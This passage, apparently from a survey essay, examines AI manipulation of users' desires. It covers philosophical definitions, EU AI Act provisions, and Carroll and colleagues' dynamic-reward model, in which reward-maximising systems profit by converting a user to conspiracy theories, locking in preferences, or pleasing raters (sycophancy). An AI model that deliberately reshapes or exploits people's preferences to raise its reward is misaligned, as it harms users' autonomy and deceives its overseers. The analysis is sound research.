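The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defence with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. In the same way, the surgeon can't avoid choosing an order, but she can choose the one her patients understand best instead of the one that gets them to agree. An assistant can't tell Tomas everything about solitude, but it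 doesn't have to pick facts by how well they persuade him.

Since each account misses some cases, we could combine them and call an influence manipulative if it meets any of several conditions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives a broad definition of this kind that does not require intent. It notes that the definition may be too wide, because it includes a story that plays on the emotions and a joke that briefly creates a false belief. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no set of conditions will work. He thinks influences resemble clear examples of manipulation to different degrees, depending on features such as how hidden they are and whether they exploit psychological weaknesses. Research on AI often mixes such features too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities, often covertly or by getting around a person's scrutiny.

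The mixture is a problem because different features need different remedies. Disclosure helps against hidden influence, but it doesn't fix a chatbot that begs its user not to log off. Anne Barnhill therefore recommends identifying which feature makes an influence objectionable instead of arguing about the definition. For Tomas this would be one-sidedness, and for the swimmer it would be forgery.

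Whether an influence is manipulative also doesn't fully settle whether it is wrong. Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her emotions to stop her. Many people would say the friend manipulated her and was right to, although it would have been better to find another way. Some philosophers wouldn't call it manipulation when Maurice's companion hid the choir's invitations, because this changed Maurice's situation and not his mind directly, but he still has a serious complaint.

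### Whether the distinction depends on free will

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that the trouble with these definitions has a deeper cause. We ordinarily think of what a person wants as coming from her free will, and we don't think of her free will as having causes of its own. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and she presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated her. Byrnes thinks this picture is false, which leads him to doubt the distinction built on it:

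1. We call an influence manipulation when the resulting action seems to come from someone else's free will instead of the person's own.
2. This treats each person's will as a starting point, with no earlier causes.
3. In fact, everything a person wants has earlier causes, including her biology, her circumstances and other people.
4. So our ordinary distinction between manipulation and good counsel doesn't match how people really work.

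Byrnes suggests that the distinction also reflects whether we approve of the influence. We call it "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't, and people who are good at influencing others tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership.

Byrnes expects the distinction between legitimate influence and manipulation to fade for an AI as it gets better at predicting people. A programmer who writes an interface doesn't wonder whether she is letting the software make its own choices, because she knows what her code will make it do. An AI that understood people equally well might see them the same way. Byrnes fears that even if such an AI wanted not to manipulate anyone, it would gradually shift people's norms towards an outcome it wanted and regard this as helpful advice.

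The third premise is hard to deny. The first is more doubtful, because none of the four accounts of manipulation mentions a will without causes. Susser and colleagues ask whether the person could notice the influence, and Noggle asks whether it leaves her with a faulty state of mind. Accounts of what makes a desire a person's own, such as Mele's, also distinguish between kinds of causes, not between caused and uncaused desires. Byrnes may be right about where our feelings about manipulation come from, but he accepts that we might still find a better definition. Everyday ideas about physics are also partly mistaken, yet many of them correspond roughly to precise ones. But he has looked through the proposals for AI and doubts that any of them provides a concept of manipulation that is both precise and useful in practice.

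Counsel differs from manipulation in what the person's agreement depends on, so better prediction doesn't by itself turn one into the other. A mathematics teacher may know for certain that a pupil will accept a proof, but she hasn't manipulated him if he accepts it because each step follows and would have rejected it if one didn't. A salesman may be equally certain that flattery will sell a car, but it would sell a bad car just as well. An AI that could predict people perfectly could distinguish these cases by predicting whether the person would still agree if the proof were flawed or the car were bad.

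### Defining deception, and living with a vague line

One of Byrnes's readers replied that we can at least define deception without free will. On this definition, one agent deceives another by telling her falsehoods or partial truths that it can predict will give her false beliefs, and she then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. This covers Bob and the button, and would also cover an assistant that won Alice's approval by persuading her that fast food was harmless. An AI that knew exactly how people worked could still apply the definition, because it refers only to preferences, beliefs and what causes them.

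The definition doesn't cover everything that worries Byrnes. Another reader pointed out that it is probably possible to manipulate someone with unsettled preferences while only making her beliefs more accurate. Tomas's case comes close to this.

Byrnes's argument is strongest for final desires. The pupil's agreement can depend on whether the proof is valid, but if Hume is right, there is no similar fact for Tomas's desire for solitude to depend on. An assistant that could predict him perfectly would know that he would want solitude if he first heard about the contented hermits, and his friends if he first heard about the night in hospital. Both stories are true, and the assistant would have to start with one of them. Unlike a human adviser, it couldn't say that it didn't know what effect it would have.

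The example of Jones helps a little, because foreseeing an effect is different from acting to produce it. The assistant could tell the stories in whatever order Tomas asked about them, without choosing that order for its effect on him. But it would still know what the effect would be, and could have chosen an order with the opposite effect. Someone who believes, unlike Hume, that some things are worth wanting can also say which order is better, namely the one that helps Tomas see what solitude and friendship are really worth.

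Other replies accept that the line is vague but deny that this matters much. One reader agreed that no sharp boundary separates manipulation from helpful information, but thought people could judge particular cases well enough to get a future they liked. For example, we can tell Daniel's case from Elsa's without knowing exactly where Finley's belongs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation. He still proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

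Byrnes considers relying on human judgement but worries that an AI could slowly change that judgement too. If people gradually came to accept more intrusive kinds of influence, an AI that followed their standards would become more intrusive with their approval. Klenk similarly imagines an AI that convinces its users that covert influence is an acceptable form of persuasion. He thinks designers shouldn't simply revise their definition of manipulation to match the users' new view.

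This is a serious objection to relying on the judgement of people the AI has already influenced, but it is less serious while people it hasn't influenced can judge instead. Someone who has never spoken to Tomas's assistant can read its conversations with him and see that they are one-sided. A vague line can guide their judgement if they formed their standards independently of the assistant. The line would offer much less protection if everyone used the same assistant, or if the judges asked it for advice.

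### The line in law and in a company's rules

Legislators have to draw a line even though philosophers disagree about where it is. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which would have banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. This resembles the accounts based on bypassing reason and hidden influence, for which subliminal messages are the standard example. The draft would not have covered Tomas's assistant, since he could read everything it said. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which brings it closer to Noggle's account. It still requires actual or likely harm, so a man who swims happily every morning because of forged messages might have no claim under it.

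A ban on purposeful manipulation raises the question of what a machine's purposes are. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act's adoption, discusses one answer. On this account, an AI system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise when the outcome happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and gains some advantage from it. Alice's assistant might meet all four conditions. It could have encouraged her instead of soothing her, and it received reward when she was satisfied. Whether it recognised her satisfaction and predicted that soothing would produce it depends on how the system works. The conditions don't require free will or any intent by the developers. The paper also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness.

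*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) focuses on a narrower case, in which an assistant subverts its users' deliberation in a non-transparent way, with results likely to favour the AI, its designers or a third party over the user. This definition would include a companion that used hidden invitations to keep Maurice talking. It would exclude an assistant that deceived a man purely for his own good, so it identifies exploitation better than paternalism. Like *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, the paper treats covertness as common in manipulation but not necessary.

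An AI developer can give its models guidance that is less exact than a law. Anthropic introduced a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). In *Claude’s constitution*, the company says it generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It keeps clear rules mainly for situations where mistakes would have very serious consequences, the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

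A model that mainly uses judgement rather than rules to assess its influence on users is closer to Cohen's view than to any single definition of manipulation. It would consider how hidden, one-sided or exploitative a reply was, and no single feature would determine whether the reply was manipulative. This helps in a case like Tomas's, where every sentence is true and the reply wouldn't break a rule against false statements. But Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate. An outsider checking a reply for one-sidedness would have to decide for herself what a fair account of solitude would have included.

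## Rules for an AI that can change the desires it serves

Anthropic's constitution describes in words how Claude should treat people. Developers also shape AI systems by rewarding them during training, which requires deciding exactly which evaluation counts. If they reward Alice's assistant for satisfying her, they must decide whether to go by what she wanted when she asked for help, what she wants when she orders fast food, or what she will want a year later. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to compare the possible answers.

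### A reward that the AI can alter

In the usual model of such training, a *Markov decision process*, the world is in some state s at each step. The AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the AI receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward function R never changes, so if R represents someone's preferences, those preferences never change in the model either.

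Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their *dynamic reward* version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, and two parts of the model then work differently:

- The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each new state of the world together with each new cognitive state. The AI's action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
- The reward function R(θ; s, a, s′) depends on θ, so the same event can earn different rewards depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

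A version of the person can evaluate events that happen while she is in some other state. When Alice makes her first request, for example, she already has a view about whether the assistant should order fast food for the later Alice. So each θ has its own best policy over n steps, the one that maximises the expected value of

Σ R(θ, t), added up over the steps t = 0 to n − 1

where R(θ, t) is short for the reward that θ assigns to what happens at step t. A cognitive state is *reachable* if at least one policy would give the person some chance of entering it. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best for every reachable θ.

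Because people also change without any AI, Carroll and colleagues measure influence against *inaction*, written π₀, a policy under which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences someone if it changes how likely her θ is to take any given course, compared with π₀. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy for it influences her. This definition doesn't require intent. If developers rewarded an AI only for behaving randomly, and its random behaviour happened to alter people's tastes, that reward would create an incentive for influence.

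What counts as doing nothing is often unclear. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a feed that ranked posts by users' votes would probably show it by default. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why it pays to convert Bob

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step his AI system can show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. The original Bob gives being shown conspiracies −100 and being left alone 10. The converted Bob gives being shown them 100 and being left alone −100. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

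| | Original Bob's evaluation | Converted Bob's evaluation | Evaluation by whichever Bob exists at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracies | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The two Bobs favour opposite policies, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The last column shows what a system maximises if developers reward it at each step for how much the user likes what it is doing. If it converts Bob, it gets −100 at the first step, because the original Bob is still judging, and 100 at every later step. Over n steps, it gets −100 + 100(n − 1) by converting him and 10n by leaving him alone. Leaving him alone gets more reward over two steps (20 instead of 0), but converting him gets more over three or more steps, reaching 9,800 instead of 1,000 over a hundred.

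Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, actions whose effects are certain, and a change that nobody can reverse. If the AI can get a higher average reward per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, then every optimal policy over a long enough period changes the person. This holds however much reward the AI loses at first, because the gain continues for as long as it operates.

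One might object that −100 is too mild, because if Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his rating of the first step should reflect all the steps that follow. But if the original Bob may choose his numbers to get the policy he wants, the converted Bob may do the same, and each can always answer with a more extreme number.

Adding up the evaluations of different selves can produce a policy that all of them reject. Suppose a woman rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, but would rate them 25 and 20 after being influenced. Both versions of her would rather the AI left her alone. Over three steps, the AI scores 15 if it does so, but 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 if it influences her twice and then stops, because this keeps her in the state where her ratings are higher. Like Pettigrew's weighted average, this sum needs a common scale for different selves.

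### Serving only the desires a person starts with

An obvious remedy is to score every step by θ₀, the person's cognitive state at the start. The original Bob would then be safe. One might also expect the AI to have no reason to change people's later desires if they aren't used to calculate its reward.

An AI that serves a person's initial desires can still make him unhappy. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would be averse to the life. Judged by his initial desires, the best policy is to get him writing and then encourage him to continue forever. Doing so turns him into someone who rates each further step at −10. After a hundred such steps his ratings would add up to −1,000, and the AI would still be following the best policy by his initial desires. The AI gets no reward for changing Derek, but it can't give him what he first wanted without changing him. Carroll and colleagues point out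 that it is easy to construct similar cases in which the person ends up arbitrarily unhappy.

Even if the AI was right to help Derek begin, it would keep urging him to continue, whatever he said. A friend might encourage him to start, but would listen when he said he wanted to stop.

A person's initial desires may also be the wrong ones to preserve. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the AI will keep him one. If he recovers his original outlook, the AI will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because he would express the same ones each time.

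Lock-in can even prevent a desire from forming. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player. She likes delivering finished dishes and doesn't care about putting onions in pots, but she would come to enjoy it if she tried it. A robot that serves her initial desires has an incentive to keep her away from the onions, even when delivering an onion would improve their score. A robot that serves her desires as they are at each step has an incentive to get her to like handling onions, because each dish needs three and she would have more to enjoy. It may block the plates until she gives up on delivering dishes and comes to enjoy handling onions instead.

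### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t, θₙ is her final state, and P₀ is a probability if the AI does nothing. EU(θ, π) is the total reward a person in state θ would expect from policy π. Each Σ sums over the steps. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total, except under ParetoUD, which sets conditions a policy must meet.

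| Objective | Formula | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final reward | Σ R(θₙ, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even with one step |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | An AI that ignores later desires has no reason to change them | It locks in bad desires and makes Derek unhappy |
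| Natural shifts reward | Σ [sum over all θ of P₀(θₜ = θ) × R(θ, t)] | People should develop as they would have done without the AI | It doesn't aim for anything better than that development, and it still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | Serving current desires is safe once influence is ruled out | It excludes helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
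| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the current step alone | An AI that can't look ahead can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for a chosen θ* | If one version of the person judges correctly, follow that one | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, π₀) for every reachable θ, and no other such policy is better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | No version of the person should do worse than without the AI | It often permits only inaction |

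The natural shifts objective fails Derek because, without the AI, he would go on dreaming of poetry and never write any, so his evaluations would remain those of an ambitious man who thinks he should be a poet. The final-reward objective gives the strangest advice, which is that the AI should keep him writing until the last step and then stop, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the years he spent writing. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward, with an idealised θ* that nobody reaches.

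Shortening an AI's planning horizon removes some incentives and creates others. A clickbait headline gains a click now but loses trust later, so a system has reason to use one only if its reward ignores what happens after the click. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored training over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait. But longer periods might instead encourage a system to cultivate compulsive habits, which take time to increase its reward.

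It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. Suppose a platform always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest session, and retrains its prediction model on what users then do. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction covers everything the user may watch afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions were accurate enough, repeated retraining would eventually produce the same policy as planning over the whole session.

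They also match the objectives to existing training methods. Training a recommender system on clicks resembles real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles final reward, because the rater judges a reply after it has had its effect. This would help to explain sycophancy. But the matches are loose, because they depend on the system being able to tell what cognitive state a person is in, and on people in the same state changing in the same ways. Raters also often judge conversations they took no part in, which gives the system an incentive to influence the raters rather than the users.

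### Requiring every version of a person to agree

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the objectives that permit any influence. Its main condition, *unambiguous desirability*, is that every reachable version of the person must consider the AI's policy at least as good as inaction. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook would favour cooking and the future teacher would favour teaching, but both of them and the present Taylor think staying stuck is the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career, even though this will change what Taylor wants. It doesn't need to compare how strongly the different selves feel, because each self only compares the policy with inaction.

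Agreement of this kind is rare. The original Bob would veto any policy that showed him conspiracies, so the AI must leave him alone. It must also leave Derek alone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction does always satisfy unambiguous desirability, since it is as good as itself, but the complete objective rules out leaving Taylor stuck because better policies are available. The paper is right, though, that the objective would often recommend inaction in practice.

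The condition also gets harder to meet as AI gets better at changing people, because every reachable self has a veto, including selves that only a manipulative policy would create. If an AI could turn Taylor into someone who enjoyed indecision, that possible Taylor would veto both careers. One could limit the veto to selves that Taylor might legitimately become, but this requires a standard of legitimacy, which ParetoUD was meant to do without.

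Unanimous agreement can also permit influence that seems wrong. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and rates his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than his target. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three, so he drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this policy to inaction. But the anxious Charlie, who worries more and still misses his target, rates his situation at −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. The difficulty seems to be that the condition requires each self to prefer the result, but doesn't separately test whether frightening someone is an acceptable way to bring it about.

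### Why the model cannot identify legitimate influence

Diana is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's numbers are the same, and the AI's actions change him in the same pattern. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. If they are right about both, no objective that uses only the structure of the model can give the right answer in both cases, because the structure is identical.

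Even if we count θ as part of the state of the world and use one reward function for everything, someone still has to decide how that function should combine Bob's two views. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward can represent an objective once someone has chosen it, provided that each state includes the history so far. This result doesn't determine whose evaluation should count.

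One could reply that the model leaves out too much. It omits whether Diana signed up for the trainer and whether the conspiracy theories misled Bob. It also doesn't let people directly evaluate a change from one set of desires to another, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Adding these details could distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that the example relies partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant. A social media system, for instance, may influence people's hobbies, travel and politics at once.

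The reply seems right. The example shows that states, rewards and probabilities of change don't describe legitimacy, but not that legitimacy is impossible to describe. To apply Ammann's criterion, for instance, we would need to know whether Diana could still stop the trainer.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between restricting an AI to benefits that nobody could dispute, which risks favouring inaction, and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh the desires a person has at different times.

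### Standards that depend on the AI's role

People may manage this partly because they know what is expected of them. A piano teacher may try to change a pupil's taste in music, but a piano tuner should not. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues similarly argue that an AI should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than the preferences of a user, its developer or humanity as a whole. The system's stakeholders would negotiate and agree on those standards.

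This could explain why Diana's and Bob's cases differ even though their numbers are the same. Getting reluctant people to exercise is part of a trainer's job, but turning people into conspiracy theorists is not part of the job of a service that finds them things to watch. It could also help with Alice's case, without anyone having to work out which Alice had the more authoritative desires. The standards for an assistant might require it to honour Alice's request to refuse her later ones, unless she cancelled the arrangement when she wasn't hungry.

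The proposal is less helpful for new roles. A friend is allowed to influence someone's tastes more freely than a salesman is, and an AI companion resembles both. If the companion's current users help to set its standards, they may approve of whatever it has already taught them to like. Even a settled role leaves some choices open. A tutor's role might permit her to develop a child's tastes but not specify which ones.

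### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would let an AI change people's preferences, but only up to a limit. In their model, as in Carroll and colleagues', preferences change over time and the AI's actions can affect them. But they separate preferences from beliefs, so that misleading someone and changing what she cares about are different events. The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being within several constraints, one of which is *bounded influence*. To apply it, one measures how far the person's expected preferences at each step are from what they would be under a baseline policy:

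distance at step 0 + distance at step 1 + … + distance at the last step ≤ B

distance at each step ≤ δ

B is the total influence budget and δ is the limit for any single step. Suppose we measure Tomas's liking for solitude from 0 to 10, and it would have stayed at 2 without his assistant. The assistant raises it to 3, 4 and 5 over the first three weeks, then leaves it there. The distance from 2 is 1 in the first week, 2 in the second and 3 in every week after that. By the eighth week these distances add up to 21, which exceeds a budget of 20, although the assistant has done nothing to change him since the third week. To stay within the budget, it might have to push him back towards his old tastes, perhaps against his wishes. A formula like this would also count heavily against a music teacher whose pupil loved Bach for the rest of his life.

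Kanwal and Tran introduce the other limit, δ, as a limit on how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time. If δ is 3, the assistant may move Tomas from his baseline of 2 to 5 in a single week but may never move him to 6, however gradually. To limit speed, the rule would have to apply to the change between one step and the next.

Comparing expected preferences also misses some influence. If a policy is equally likely to raise Tomas's liking for solitude to 4 or lower it to 0, the expected value is still 2 and the measured distance is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares all the probabilities rather than an average.

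These faults can probably be fixed. Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch and leave open the size of the limits and the choice of baseline. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. In such cases, the budget would limit how much the AI could help.

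A budget also doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of changing someone by the same amount. Other constraints in the model are supposed to do this, but they are weaker against thorough influence. One forbids the AI to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It would stop an assistant from lying to Tomas, but perhaps not from telling him only truths that favor one side. Another requires that he not reject the outcome when he looks back on it with his final preferences, and a third limits conflict among his preferences. An assistant could satisfy both by changing him completely. The budget is therefore the main protection against an AI that is good at producing approval.

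The strictest limit on how much an AI may change people's desires would be zero. The AI researcher Max Harms suggested something similar in 2024, as a stopgap. He would penalise an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage even harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, since plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only final desires, the things people want for their own sake. His proposal would let an AI tell someone that a shop is closed, even though this changes the person's plans for the afternoon. But Harms worries about an AI that changes his values by telling him a series of facts, and he wants the penalty to cover that.

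Limiting how much an AI can change each user's desires may not protect a society. An assistant could move ten million people slightly in the same direction without exceeding the limit for any of them, and together they might change what everyone else regards as normal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines alignment across a population, including how it interacts with social connections and differences between people.

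### Informing people without aiming at what they will want

Another approach restricts what an AI aims at instead of how much it changes people. Byrnes considers an AI that gives people relevant information but has no goal for what they end up wanting. Tomas might still come to want solitude after talking to such an AI, but it wouldn't have chosen its facts to produce that result. If he didn't, the AI would have no reason to push him toward it.

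Byrnes likes much about this idea, but rejects it for what he considers the most important use of advanced AI, discovering unfamiliar truths and explaining them to people. A good explainer notices when the listener is confused and tries a different approach, so she is aiming to affect what happens in the listener's mind. Byrnes thinks that an AI with no such aim would give careless or incomprehensible explanations. He also doubts that an AI could aim to affect people's beliefs without also aiming to affect their desires, because beliefs and desires are entangled.

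This is a strong objection to an AI that has no aims at all concerning people's minds. A narrower rule avoids it by letting the AI aim for someone to understand a choice, but not for them to make a particular decision. A teacher can try hard to help her class understand both sides of a referendum without minding how anyone votes. Similarly, developers could reward Tomas's assistant if Tomas could explain why some hermits were content and others gave up, but not for his choosing either life. Somebody else could write the questions that test his understanding, to make the reward harder to exploit.

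Entanglement remains a problem for this rule. Whoever writes the questions decides which facts Tomas should understand, and a different set of facts might leave him with different desires. An AI that is wrong about a subject would also work hard to correct people who are right. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that the dedicated explainer Byrnes hopes for is hard to tell apart from a sincere conspiracy theorist. The rule would remove the assistant's incentive to favour one choice, but its mistakes and the selection of questions could still affect what Tomas wants.

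A ban on trying to change people's desires would also rule out some help that they want. For example, an AI could not help Giang, who would like to value frivolity more. Another of Byrnes's readers suggested that an AI should not try to influence beliefs except in ways permitted for the situation. A similar rule for desires could let an AI help Giang by treating a person's own request as permission, as long as the AI had not induced the request. Under this rule, Alice's first request would have allowed her assistant to strengthen her wish to be healthy, but not to make her care less about her health.
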